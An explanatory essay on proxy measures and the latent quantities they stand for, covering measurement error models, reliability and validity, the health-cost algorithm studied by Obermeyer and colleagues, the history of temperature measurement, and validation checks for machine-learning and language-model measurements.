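# Proxy measures, the hidden quantities they stand for, and how to combine several imperfect ones

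## What a proxy is and how it relates to the quantity behind it

A proxy is an observed measure that people use in place of a quantity they cannot observe directly. For example, someone who wants better health cannot measure health directly, so she checks her phone's step count, which is easy to obtain and is related to health. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* lists other examples: test scores for education, gross domestic product for welfare, and citation counts for good research.

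The latent quantity, θ (theta), is the quantity of interest. Psychologists call it a construct. X is the proxy. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, treat even a person's height as latent, because nobody can measure it without error. The ruler may be tilted, its marks may be coarse, or the person reading it may make a mistake. Height also has to be defined before it can be measured. Shoes do not count towards it for most purposes but may matter to the designer of a doorway, and sitting height may be more relevant for a wheelchair user.

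A measurement model is an explicit statement of how the proxies relate to the latent quantity and to their errors. Anyone who uses a proxy assumes some such relationship, even if they never write it down. A researcher who treats income as socioeconomic status, for example, assumes that status equals income and that the income figures contain no error. Either assumption can fail without the other. Only the second failed in Universal Credit, the British benefits system. Jacobs and Wallach, citing a Human Rights Watch report, describe how the system totalled wages over a rolling month, so that a claimant paid £1,000 on March 30 and £1,000 on April 29 could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefit as a result.

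### The basic equation

For a single proxy, the usual model fits on one line:

X = a + λθ + e

The offset a is the value X would have, apart from error, if θ were zero. The scale λ (lambda) is how many units X changes when θ changes by one. The error e is whatever remains. If θ is temperature in Celsius and X is the reading on a Fahrenheit thermometer, then a is 32 and λ is 1.8, and neither causes a problem because users know both and can convert back. An offset becomes a bias when the user does not know about it or does not correct for it. An unknown λ stretches or shrinks every difference in θ, and a λ of zero means that X carries no information about θ.

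Random error varies unpredictably from one reading to the next and averages zero, so the mean of many readings approaches a + λθ. The standard assumption is slightly stronger, requiring the error to average zero at every value of θ, not just overall. *Generalized measurement error* traces this condition to the statisticians Pearson and Spearman and calls models that adopt it "classical". The condition fails easily, for example when heavy drinkers understate their drinking and light drinkers overstate theirs. The errors may then average zero across the whole survey but not within either group.

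In another common case, the true values scatter around the proxy rather than the proxy around them. When researchers give every resident of a district the district's average pollution level, for example, the recorded value is fixed and the true exposures vary around it. Epidemiologists call this Berkson error, and *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects* contrasts it with classical error. A proxy with Berkson error varies less than the quantity it stands for, whereas one with classical error (and λ equal to 1) varies more.

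Most of the numbers from here on come from three invented proxies, A, B and C. Let θ have mean 0 and variance 1 in some population. Each proxy equals θ plus an error, so a is 0 and λ is 1 for all three. The errors are independent of θ and of one another, and the proxies differ only in the size of their errors.

| Proxy | Error variance | Total variance | Share of variance due to θ | Correlation with θ |
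|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.58 |

The last column follows from the second. If the error variance is v, the proxy's total variance is 1 + v, its covariance with θ is 1, and its correlation with θ is therefore 1/√(1 + v).

It is optimistic to assume that proxies have independent errors. Shared error is error that two or more proxies have in common, and it lets them agree while both are wrong. Suppose B and a second proxy for θ, B′, each have an error variance of 1. If their errors are independent, the two correlate at 0.50. If half of each one's error variance comes from a common source, their correlation rises to 0.75, yet each still correlates with θ at 0.71. An analyst who judged the pair by their agreement would think they had improved, even though the second reading now adds less information. Jacobs and Wallach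 give a real example. COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to score a defendant's risk of reoffending, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. Its scores would probably correlate with those of any other tool built on arrests, but that agreement could not reveal false arrests or crimes for which the police arrested nobody.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the share of a proxy's variation that is repeatable, whether or not that variation reflects the latent quantity. Validity is how well the proxy, in a particular use, measures the latent quantity it is said to measure. Jacobs and Wallach compare reliability to precision in statistics and validity to the absence of bias. The comparison is rough, as two simple cases show.

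Suppose a bathroom scale always reads 3 kg too high. Its readings are perfectly reliable and correlate perfectly with true weight. They are also valid for tracking a diet, because the 3 kg error cancels when one reading is subtracted from another. But they are not valid for setting a drug dose by body weight unless the nurse first subtracts 3 kg. Without that correction, a 12 kg child would be recorded as 15 kg and get a quarter too much of the drug.

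The other case is a questionnaire meant to measure ability in mathematics, whose problems come wrapped in long paragraphs, so that mostly it picks up reading skill. Write φ for reading skill and suppose, for the sake of the arithmetic, that φ has variance 1 and is independent of θ, and that

X = 0.3θ + 0.9φ + e, with error variance 0.10.

The total variance is 0.09 + 0.81 + 0.10 = 1. The first two parts, 90% of the variation, repeat when pupils sit the test again, so their marks barely change, but the correlation with mathematical ability is only 0.3. Proxy C is much noisier, with a reliability of 0.33, yet it correlates with its θ at 0.58. Subtracting a constant from the questionnaire's scores would not fix it, because that only moves the zero, and the fault is in what the questionnaire responds to.

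When the error is pure noise, a proxy's correlation with θ cannot exceed the square root of its reliability. A, B and C reach this limit because θ is the only thing in them that repeats. The questionnaire's correlation with θ is far below its limit of 0.95.

Low reliability is easier to detect than low validity, because it takes only a second reading. Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction*, which Jacobs and Wallach draw on, describes Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years' experience. A model that rated teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores gave him 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teaching ability is unlikely to change that fast. Some quantities do change between readings, though, and then the difference reflects a change in θ rather than a fault in the proxy. Checking validity requires evidence from outside the proxy, and theorists disagree about which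 kinds of evidence the term should cover.

### Reflective and formative proxies

The basic equation has θ on the right-hand side, as a thing that drives the proxy. A fever drives a thermometer reading in that way, and a proxy that the latent quantity causes is a reflective proxy. Other proxies are components. A house, a car and a savings account do not result from a household's wealth; they add up to it. A component that helps make up the quantity is a formative proxy, and its equation is turned about:

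θ = w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ + … + wₖXₖ

where each w is the weight of one component. Millimet and Paloyo (2026), in *On the (Mis)Use of Composite Indices*, use household assets as an example of the formative kind and financial literacy, as a quiz measures it, as an example of the reflective kind. Four contrasts tell the two apart. They come from Jarvis, MacKenzie and Podsakoff (2003), in *A Critical Review of Construct Indicators and Measurement Model Misspecification*, a review of marketing research that applies well beyond marketing.

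The basic difference is the direction of causation. Literacy produces the quiz answers, whereas assets produce wealth. Quiz questions are therefore interchangeable in a way that assets are not. A quiz that loses one of its twenty questions still measures literacy, slightly less well, but a total that leaves out the house is no longer wealth. Franke, Preacher and Rigdon (2008) quote Bollen and Lennox as saying that "omitting an indicator is omitting a part of the construct". Quiz answers must also correlate with one another, because literacy affects them all, but assets need not, since a household may own a valuable house and no car, or keep everything in savings. Nor do assets need to share causes and effects, as quiz answers should. A course in personal finance should affect all the answers, while a rise in house prices changes the value of only one asset.

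A lack of correlation is therefore a warning sign in a reflective measure but not in a formative one. If two quiz questions do not correlate, that suggests one of them measures something else. Two assets can both belong in a measure without correlating, and an analyst who drops one for that reason damages the measure. Errors in a reflective proxy come from outside influences on each reading, such as lucky guesses or a bored respondent, while errors in a formative measure, as Millimet and Paloyo point out, come from wrong weights or missing components, which are equivalent to components whose weights are wrongly set to zero.

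One latent quantity can have both reflective and formative proxies. Blundell and colleagues, whom Millimet and Paloyo cite, treat people's own ratings of their health as reflective and objective health measures as formative. The form of an equation does not establish the direction of causation. Jacobs and Wallach say that income contributes to socioeconomic status, which is a formative reading, but in one of their models income varies randomly around status, which is the reflective form. Choosing between the two requires an argument about what causes what. Sometimes neither the proxy nor the quantity causes the other. In a primary school, for example, shoe size predicts reading skill because both increase with age.

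### Three ways of being simpler than the quantity

The terms "reflective" and "formative" describe how a proxy is connected to θ. Neth instead asks how a proxy is simpler than the value it replaces, which is the useful question when someone intends to maximise the proxy.

A proxy may omit features of the quantity it stands for. Health depends on diet, sleep, blood pressure and many other things that a step count leaves out. Neth calls this a subset proxy and thinks it results naturally from limited measurement, since people count what is easy to count.

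A proxy may include every feature that determines the true value but combine them with a cruder formula. Suppose the true value of an option is 3x + y, and someone who does not know the weights uses x + y. An option with x = 2 and y = 1 has a true value of 7 and a proxy value of 3, while an option with x = 0 and y = 4 scores 4 on both. Choosing by the proxy gives the second option, which is worse, even though the proxy includes both features and the measurements are accurate.

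A proxy may also contain none of the features that matter and just correlate with them, as children's shoe size does with their reading ability. The user watches it only because it has so far moved together with the quantity they care about. Such a proxy can be very accurate, but its accuracy depends entirely on the correlation continuing, so this kind of proxy gives the user the most reason to worry if circumstances change.

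### Describing, comparing and serving as a target

Whether a proxy is good enough depends on what somebody will do with it, and the demands rise from one use to the next.

For description, X and θ only need to be associated in the population at hand. Shoe size can be used to guess which children in a school can read, and a user can still learn something about a person's level of θ from proxy C, even though it is a poor proxy.

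Comparing people requires more of a proxy. If two people's true values differ by one unit and the errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, proxy A puts the two in the right order 84% of the time, B 76% and C 69%. Repeated readings improve those odds, provided that a and λ are the same for everyone. If a or λ differs between people, repetition does not remove the error this causes. For example, according to a study that Jacobs and Wallach cite, men and women both overstate their height on dating websites, but men do it more often and by more. A researcher who compared average heights from the profiles would therefore find too large a gap between men and women, and adding more profiles would make her estimate more precise without correcting it.

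Errors in a proxy can also distort explanations, because an error that varies with another variable looks like an effect of that variable. American health systems have used the cost of patients' past care as a proxy for their need for care when choosing people for programmes of extra help. Obermeyer and colleagues, whose study Jacobs and Wallach discuss, found that Black patients had much lower costs than white patients with comparable needs, because they had less access to care. In the model they analysed, only 18% of the patients picked for extra help were Black. Cost may track need fairly well within each group, but it is misleading when used to compare need between the groups.

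Using a proxy as a target is its hardest test, because people now act on X itself. In the basic equation, they can raise X by raising either θ or e. A woman whose employer rewards steps can walk more, or she can shake her phone. The correlation of 0.82 between proxy A and θ can't be used to predict which she will do, because it comes from readings taken when nobody was trying to raise the proxy. The effect of raising X also depends on whether the proxy is a result of the latent quantity or a part of it. Cooling a thermometer doesn't reduce a fever, but adding to a genuine component of wealth does raise wealth, unless the household funds the increase from components that nobody counts. Neth describes a university department that maximises its number of publications. At first research improves, but later the staff publish many variations on the same paper, and the count keeps rising while research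 gets worse. This is proxy failure, in which raising a proxy eventually lowers the latent quantity.

Two well-known statements of this concern date from the 1970s. The American psychologist Donald Campbell wrote that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more apt "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". The British economist Charles Goodhart told a conference in Sydney in 1975 that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for the sake of control.

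Goodhart's remark was about monetary policy. Central banks had each targeted the measure of the money supply that seemed most stably related to incomes, and hence to inflation, and the relationships then broke down worst for the measures they had picked. In his own account, reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls the remark a humorous throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later restated it in the form most people quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Goodhart's own claim is narrower than proxy failure, because a regularity can collapse, and leave the proxy useless as a guide, without the latent quantity getting any worse. Campbell's claim goes further, since he thought the process behind the number would suffer too.

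## Choosing a proxy and testing whether it measures the right thing

People often choose a proxy because somebody has already recorded it. Cost came to stand for need in the American care-management programmes mentioned earlier because insurers know almost exactly what each patient costs, while nobody records how much care each patient needs. The programmes give patients with complex illnesses extra appointments and attention from dedicated nurses. They are expensive, and health systems use algorithms to decide who gets a place. By industry estimates, such algorithms score about 200 million Americans a year.

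In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used of these tools. They had the algorithm's inputs and predictions, along with later medical records, for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs but not race, to predict each patient's total cost in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their score was above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

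At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, among patients with equal scores, Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and more anaemia.

A standard check, calibration across groups, would have missed this. A score is calibrated if people with the same score go on to have the same average outcome, whichever group they belong to. The algorithm was close to calibrated for costs. In the top 5% of scores, care went on to cost $35,541 a year for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that transport, work and childcare keep some insured patients from seeing a doctor, and that discrimination and lost trust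 may also contribute.

In the basic equation, cost = a + λ × need, the offset a is lower for Black patients. Suppose that each extra condition adds $1,800 to a year's costs and that a is $1,800 lower for Black patients. A Black patient with five conditions then costs as much as a white patient with four, so an algorithm that predicts cost perfectly gives them the same score. Leaving race out of the inputs did not close this gap, and more data or a better algorithm would not close it either, because the problem was the use of cost as the label, the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict.

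To see how much the label mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same patients, changing only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
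| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Choosing a label involves a trade-off. A health system that wants to find its most expensive patients should predict cost, but the illness label is about 40% better at finding the sickest patients, and it nearly doubles the share of Black patients among those selected. The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

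Doctors at the hospital made the final enrolment decisions, but they corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from those with the same scores would have given 18.3%, while picking those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%.

### How a label can differ from the intended outcome

Cost measures the wrong thing when it is used as a proxy for need. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) calls this outcome measurement error and lists four other problems that can arise even when the label contains no error. All four occur because earlier decisions affected which outcomes happened or were recorded.

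Suppose a school wants to tutor the pupils who would otherwise fail. In past years it tutored every pupil in one group, and 20% of them failed, though 60% would have failed without help. It tutored nobody in a second group, and 30% of them failed. A model trained on these results will rank the second group as the greater risk, and a school that follows it will send the tutors there. This is an intervention effect. The school recorded its exam results correctly, but it needed to know how many pupils would have failed without tutoring.

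A bank that predicts repayment has a different problem, because it learns whether people repay only if it has lent to them. Guerdan and colleagues call this problem selective labels. The missing outcomes are rarely random. If loan officers used to turn down most applicants from one district, the records will contain few borrowers from there, and this selection bias will probably make a model's predictions worse for that district. The officers may also have acted on things they never wrote down. Suppose they lent to applicants with short credit histories only when the applicant impressed them in person, and their impressions were accurate. Most people with short histories in the records will then have repaid, so a model that relies on those records will lend to applicants the officers would have refused. This is confounding, in which something unrecorded influences both the decision and the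 outcome.

None of the four problems arises when the decision cannot affect the outcome, as when someone estimates the number of jellybeans in a picture. Laboratory studies of how people work with algorithms tend to use such tasks. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 of these experiments and found that 66 relied on the assumptions that the label was the true target, that the person and the algorithm saw the same information, and that decisions had no effect on outcomes. Results from those experiments may not apply in a hospital or a court.

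Guerdan and colleagues recommend keeping the measurement model separate from the prediction model, which connects the inputs to the label. Developers normally test a system by checking its predictions against data they held back. This tests only the prediction model, because the held-back data contain the same label, with the same faults.

One way to examine the measurement model is to imagine that the prediction model is perfect. Chouldechova and colleagues proposed this method and call it the Oracle Test. Any concern that remains must be about something other than predictive accuracy. Health cost fails the test because a perfect forecast of cost would still rank a Black patient below an equally sick white one.

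Another check, outcome cross-validation, needs data. The developer trains a model on one proxy and tests how well it predicts several others. Obermeyer and colleagues judged that each of the three hospital models predicted the other two models' outcomes reasonably well, so a developer who looked only at the overall figures might have kept the cost label. The difference in which patients the models selected appeared only when the researchers counted patients by race. Developers should therefore also run this check within each group for whom the proxy might work differently.

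### Measuring temperature without a true thermometer

Any measure used to check a proxy for health will be another proxy. Obermeyer and colleagues checked cost against the number of chronic conditions in a patient's record, but a condition enters the record only after a doctor diagnoses it. The Black patients in the study made fewer outpatient visits than the white patients (4.3 a year against 4.9) despite being sicker, so the count may understate the gap in illness. Laboratory results avoid some of this problem, though only for patients who had the tests.

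Scientists had the same difficulty with temperature. *Inventing Temperature*, a set of NYU lecture slides, describes the problem, closely following a book by the philosopher Hasok Chang. Early thermometer makers marked 0 where the liquid stood in freezing water and 100 where it stood in boiling water, then divided the space between into equal steps. These thermometers agreed only at those two points. When a mercury thermometer read 50, an alcohol thermometer read 44 and a water thermometer read 26.

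Each scale assumed that its liquid expanded evenly as it warmed. Testing that assumption would have required plotting the liquid's volume against the true temperature, which could only be found with a thermometer. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement, and others call it the coordination problem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains. It arises whenever people infer a hidden quantity from a visible one using a rule they cannot check without already knowing the hidden quantity.

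In 1772, Jean-André De Luc tried to avoid the problem by mixing water. Water froze at 0 and boiled at 80 on his scale, so mixing equal amounts of freezing and boiling water should have given 40. The mercury thermometer came closest, reading 38.6, while the alcohol thermometer read 33.7 and the water thermometer 19.2. De Luc concluded that mercury was naturally suited to thermometers. But his calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree of warming. John Dalton's theory of heat implied that the mixtures were hotter than De Luc had calculated, and René-Just Haüy's implied that they were cooler. Settling this required measuring heat and temperature, which again required a thermometer that everyone trusted.

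Henri Victor Regnault, whose results appeared in 1847, set the theories aside and used a less demanding test. He reasoned that all thermometers of a good type should give the same reading in the same circumstances, a requirement he called comparability. Mercury thermometers failed this test because the glass expands too, and different kinds of glass expand differently. When an air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer in one kind of glass read 354.0 and another read 360.5. Regnault then compared two air thermometers filled at different densities, and at temperatures up to about 340°C they never differed by more than 0.3°C. He used air thermometers for high temperatures from then on.

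His test assumed only that an object has a single temperature at any one time. Assuming so little strengthened the test but limited what he could conclude. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026) points out that Regnault had shown the air thermometer to be more consistent than its rivals without proving it correct. He was also lucky that there was a clear winner. If two kinds of thermometer had each been perfectly consistent but disagreed with one another, or if every kind had failed, comparability would not have settled the choice.

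Regnault's air thermometer even had a mercury thermometer inside it, to measure the air temperature in some thin tubes. Chang thinks this was legitimate, partly because the tubes held so little air that an error in their temperature hardly changed the result. *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement* (Tal, 2013) describes Chang's general view that a concept and its instruments improve each other in turns. People began with a rough sense of hot and cold and built crude instruments that mostly agreed with it. They came to trust the instruments over their senses where the two conflicted, and used those instruments to build better ones. This reasoning is circular, but each round makes the measurements more consistent and lets scientists test their theories more precisely.

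Comparability is also a useful test outside physics, provided that the tester varies the feature that might be causing the error. Regnault found the fault in mercury thermometers because he varied the glass. The mathematics questionnaire described earlier was mainly a test of reading because its paragraphs were long. It would pass a comparison with another wordy questionnaire but fail one with a test that set the same problems in plain figures.

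Tal doubts that measures of well-being can improve in the way thermometers did. If two questionnaires give different answers about who has a good life, the disagreement may be partly ethical, and making the answers more consistent will not resolve it. In *The problem of coordination and the pursuit of structural constraints in psychology*, Kellen treats the coordination problem as general and blames psychology's slow progress partly on a failure to acknowledge it.

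### What makes a measure valid

Psychologists approached the same problem through the idea of validity. In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association set out to specify what a publisher should investigate before selling a test. Its work led to a paper by Cronbach and Meehl (1955). *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* proposed judging a test of an unobservable quantity by how well its scores fit a network of predicted relations, which it called a nomological network.

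Suppose someone writes a questionnaire to measure anxiety. Theory predicts that scores will rise before an examination, fall after successful treatment, correlate with a faster heartbeat and have little to do with vocabulary. Each prediction that comes true supports both the questionnaire and the theory. A failed prediction is harder to interpret, since the questionnaire may be bad, the theory may be wrong or the experiment may have been badly run. The physicist Pierre Duhem made the same point about physics experiments, which test a group of assumptions at once.

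Few psychologists have done what Cronbach and Meehl asked. Schimmack's *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* argues that researchers often use the term "construct validity" but seldom quantify it, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Anna Alexandrova accepts the method in principle but objects that researchers who study happiness often avoid having a theory of it and rely on what respondents already believe, which leaves no network to test.

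A statistical model that fits the answers is no substitute. The Rasch model, for example, assumes that a person of ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability P, where

log(P / (1 − P)) = θ − b

A person whose ability is one unit above a question's difficulty should get it right 73% of the time. If the answers follow this pattern, that is some evidence that the questions measure a single quantity, but it doesn't show which one. Answers to the long-winded mathematics questions could fit the model very well even if θ mostly represented reading skill.

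A deeper objection to relying on a network of correlations is that the wrong measure may also fit it. In a primary school, a measure of reading skill should rise with age, vocabulary and skill in arithmetic. Shoe size also rises with all three, but we can rule it out because teaching a child to read does not increase her shoe size.

The psychologist Denny Borsboom and his colleagues define validity by this kind of cause. They consider a test valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Correlations with other measures may be evidence of validity, but they don't constitute it. The definition excludes shoe size. It also requires researchers to explain how the attribute produces the score, which is a good habit for anyone choosing a proxy.

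The definition is otherwise easy to meet. Mathematical ability weakly affects marks on the long-winded questionnaire, so the questionnaire would count as a valid test of mathematics, and cost would count as a valid measure of need for care because need affects cost. Defenders of the causal view can consistently reply that validity is only the first requirement, and that precision and fairness between groups are separate matters. But a hospital choosing a label cares about precision and fairness at least as much as validity. The definition also does not suit formative proxies, because a household's wealth does not cause its house.

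Samuel Messick, an American psychologist who worked on educational tests, had taken the opposite view. In an influential 1989 chapter, he argued that validity belongs to the interpretations and uses of scores rather than to the test itself, and that the consequences of using a test are part of the evidence. He was mainly concerned that a test may leave out part of what it should measure or be affected by something irrelevant. When a test has bad effects, the tester should find out whether one of these faults caused them. Cost has both faults as a measure of need, because it leaves out untreated need and is affected by how easily a patient can get to a doctor.

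Critics think that this mixes two questions. If an employer takes his workers' temperatures and sends the feverish ones home without pay, the policy may be cruel, but the thermometer still measures temperature just as well. Messick's position is consistent with this example, because the harm does not come from a fault in the readings. The critics object to calling the whole inquiry "validity". For someone choosing a proxy, the disagreement is largely about words. She needs to find out separately whether the quantity affects the proxy, what else affects the proxy, and what will happen to people if she acts on it.

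### Two traits and two methods

In 1959 Donald Fiske and Donald Campbell, whose later warning about quantitative indicators is quoted above, published a practical way to find out what affects a measure besides the trait it is meant to measure. The researcher measures at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and compares all the correlations. Suppose a firm wants to measure how diligent and how kind its employees are. Each employee rates himself on both traits, and a colleague rates him on both. The results below are invented, and each measure's reliability is in brackets on the diagonal.

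| | Diligence, self | Kindness, self | Diligence, colleague | Kindness, colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diligence, self | (0.74) | | | |
| Kindness, self | 0.35 | (0.74) | | |
| Diligence, colleague | 0.42 | 0.08 | (0.61) | |
| Kindness, colleague | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.32 | (0.61) |

The two ratings of diligence correlate at 0.42, and so do the two ratings of kindness. This is convergence, meaning that different methods agree about the same trait. Discrimination requires measures of different traits to agree less. They do here, although 0.42 is not far above the 0.35 correlation between employees' ratings of their own diligence and kindness.

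People's self-ratings of diligence and kindness correlate at 0.35, but the correlation is only 0.08 when different people rate the two traits. The traits are the same in both comparisons, so the difference must come from the method. Some people think well of themselves and give themselves high marks for everything. Colleagues likewise give high marks to people they like, which is why their ratings of the two traits correlate at 0.32.

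These correlations come from a simple model. Let the true traits have variance 1 and correlate at 0.2. Each self-rating is 0.7 times the trait, plus 0.5 times the employee's general opinion of himself, plus noise. Each colleague's rating is 0.6 times the trait, plus 0.5 times how much the colleague likes him, plus noise. Every rating has a total variance of 1, and the general opinions are independent of the traits and of each other. The correlations then follow:

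- same trait, different methods: 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42
- different traits, both self-rated: 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.35
- different traits, different methods: 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.08

A self-rating correlates with true diligence at 0.7, well above the 0.42 in the table. The 0.42 also reflects flaws in the colleague's rating, so a low correlation between two measures may be mainly due to flaws in one of them.

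Now suppose that people's general opinions of themselves and one another matter more. Self-ratings depend on the trait with weight 0.5 and on self-regard with weight 0.7, while colleagues' ratings depend on the trait with weight 0.4 and on their general opinion of the employee with weight 0.67. The reliabilities stay at 0.74 and 0.61, so a firm that checked only reliability would notice no change. But the two ratings of diligence correlate at only 0.20, while an employee's ratings of his own diligence and kindness correlate at 0.54. The ratings now mostly measure how people feel about themselves and one another.

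The matrix works only if the methods have different sources of error. If colleagues form their opinions partly from how employees talk about themselves, the two ratings will contain shared error and agree more than they should. In the first version of the example, a correlation of 0.5 between self-regard and the colleague's liking would raise the correlation between the two ratings of diligence from 0.42 to about 0.54. Two proxies from the same insurance claims have this weakness, as do two questionnaires that a respondent fills in at one sitting.

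### Machine learning and language models as measuring instruments

Jacobs and Wallach brought these ideas from psychology and the social sciences into machine learning. Their tests include face validity (whether a measure looks plausible), content validity (whether it covers the whole quantity), the convergent and discriminant tests of the matrix, and predictive validity. They also include hypothesis validity (whether the measure reproduces relations people already have good reason to believe) and consequential validity, which comes from Messick. The table applies these tests to cost as a measure of a patient's need for care, using figures from Obermeyer and colleagues.

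| Test | Result for cost |
|---|---|
| Face | Passes: sicker patients generally receive more care |
| Content | Fails: cost leaves out illness that nobody treated |
| Convergent | Passes overall: cost and health needs correlate highly |
| Discriminant | Fails: with the same specific illnesses, Black patients cost $1,144 a year less |
| Predictive | Mixed: predicted cost finds people with chronic conditions, but less well than predicted illness does |
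| Hypothesis | Fails: Black patients had 58% more active illnesses than white patients, but their costs were only 12% higher |
| Consequential | Fails: Black patients were 17.7% of those picked automatically, against 46.5% in a simulation with no gap in health at equal scores |

Cost passes the tests that developers are most likely to run, but its failures appear when someone compares groups or asks what it leaves out. Jacobs and Wallach also treat fairness itself as a latent quantity that formulas measure imperfectly. The hospital algorithm, for example, was roughly fair by a formula based on cost but unfair by the same formula based on illness. All of these tests also apply to benchmarks meant to measure the abilities of AI systems.

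Researchers also use machine learning to measure things in text, for example with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar lists. To measure anger, a researcher might collect some angry reviews and some calm ones, subtract the average list for the calm reviews from the average for the angry ones, and score new texts by how far they lie in that direction. But the two sets may differ in other ways, which would also affect the score. Suppose the angry reviews are higher by 2 on anger and by 1 on informality, so that a new text scores 2 × anger + informality. A chatty, good-humoured text with anger 0 and informality 4 then scores 4, which is higher than the 3 scored by a furious formal letter with anger 1.5 and informality 0. If the angry and calm reviews are equally informal, the informality term disappears, and the two texts score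 0 and 3.

Another method is to have a language model follow written instructions to code each text, for example as toxic or harmless. Researchers usually check the model's codes against those of human readers, but the human codes are also a proxy. Guerdan and colleagues cite studies in which human codes varied substantially with who the readers were, what context they saw and how the instructions were worded. Even if the human codes were perfect, agreement with them would not show that the model was responding to the right feature of the text.

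Suppose human readers code 1,000 comments and find 200 toxic. Swearing appears in 180 of the toxic comments and 20 of the 800 harmless ones. A rule that labels every comment with a swear word toxic, without measuring hostility, agrees with the readers on 180 + 780 = 960 comments, or 96%. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement that corrects for chance, is 0.875, which most researchers would consider excellent. A language model with the same results might be detecting hostility, or it might be doing little more than detecting swear words. The model's explanations of its codes aren't enough to tell which, because a model can give a sensible reason that had no influence on its answer.

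The difference matters when a researcher uses the codes to compare groups. Imagine a second forum where 20% of comments are again toxic and 90% of those again contain swearing, but where friends also swear cheerfully in 30% of the harmless comments. The swearing rule would label 42% of this forum's comments toxic (18% correctly and 24% wrongly), compared with 20% in the first forum. The researcher would report that the second forum was about twice as toxic, even though 20% of comments were toxic in both.

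A better test changes one feature at a time. The researcher rewrites hostile comments politely, keeping the threat or insult, and adds swearing to friendly ones. Human readers confirm that the hostility has not changed, and the model codes the original and edited versions. If its codes change with the swearing, it has been measuring the wrong thing, however well it agreed with people before. This is the causal test that Borsboom's definition requires, and it is much easier to run on a text than on a patient because a researcher can rewrite a comment as often as she likes. The test catches only the faults she thinks to look for, so she should begin with the comments on which the model and the readers disagreed.

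## Checking whether a proxy still works after conditions change

The tests described so far can show that a proxy works for certain people at a certain time. Afterwards, either a or λ in the basic equation, X = a + λθ + e, may change. Gaming and selection can change them, but so can events that involve no attempt to make a number look good. The physical link between the hidden quantity and the proxy may weaken, the people taking the measurements may become stricter, or a treatment may affect the outcome in a way the proxy doesn't reflect.

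### Tree rings and thermometers

Few thermometer records go back further than the nineteenth century, so climate scientists estimate earlier temperatures from tree rings. Near the treeline, the northern or upper limit of forest, cold summers limit growth. In warm summers, trees there tend to add wider rings and form denser wood late in the season. Researchers drill narrow cores from living trees, measure each ring and average the results over many trees.

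To turn rings into degrees, researchers need years with both rings and thermometer readings. They estimate a and λ from some of those years (the calibration period) and use the estimates to predict temperatures in the rest (the verification period). *The influence of decision-making in tree ring-based climate reconstructions* (Büntgen, Allen and colleagues, 2021) did this for the average of 15 reconstructions, splitting the record into 1794–1905 and 1906–2015. The correlations with measured temperature were between 0.67 and 0.75. For year-to-year changes, they were only 0.46 to 0.54, so part of the agreement came from slow changes that appear in both the rings and the thermometer readings.

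A correlation can miss a serious failure. Suppose that five summers in the verification period are 1.0, 1.4, 0.8, 1.6 and 1.2°C warmer than the calibration average, and that the trees indicate exactly 1°C too little every time. The correlation is a perfect 1, yet the trees have missed most of the warming. Climate scientists therefore also use the reduction of error, which compares the predictions with a simple guess:

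RE = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared errors from guessing the calibration average)

The coefficient of efficiency, CE, is the same except that the guess is the verification period's own average. A positive value means the predictions beat the guess. Here RE = 1 − 5/7.6 = 0.34, which looks acceptable because the old average is an even worse guide to the warmer summers than the trees are. CE = 1 − 5/0.4 = −11.5, which shows that the predictions failed. The reconstruction that Büntgen and colleagues checked passed both tests, with RE between 0.44 and 0.74 and CE between 0.23 and 0.45.

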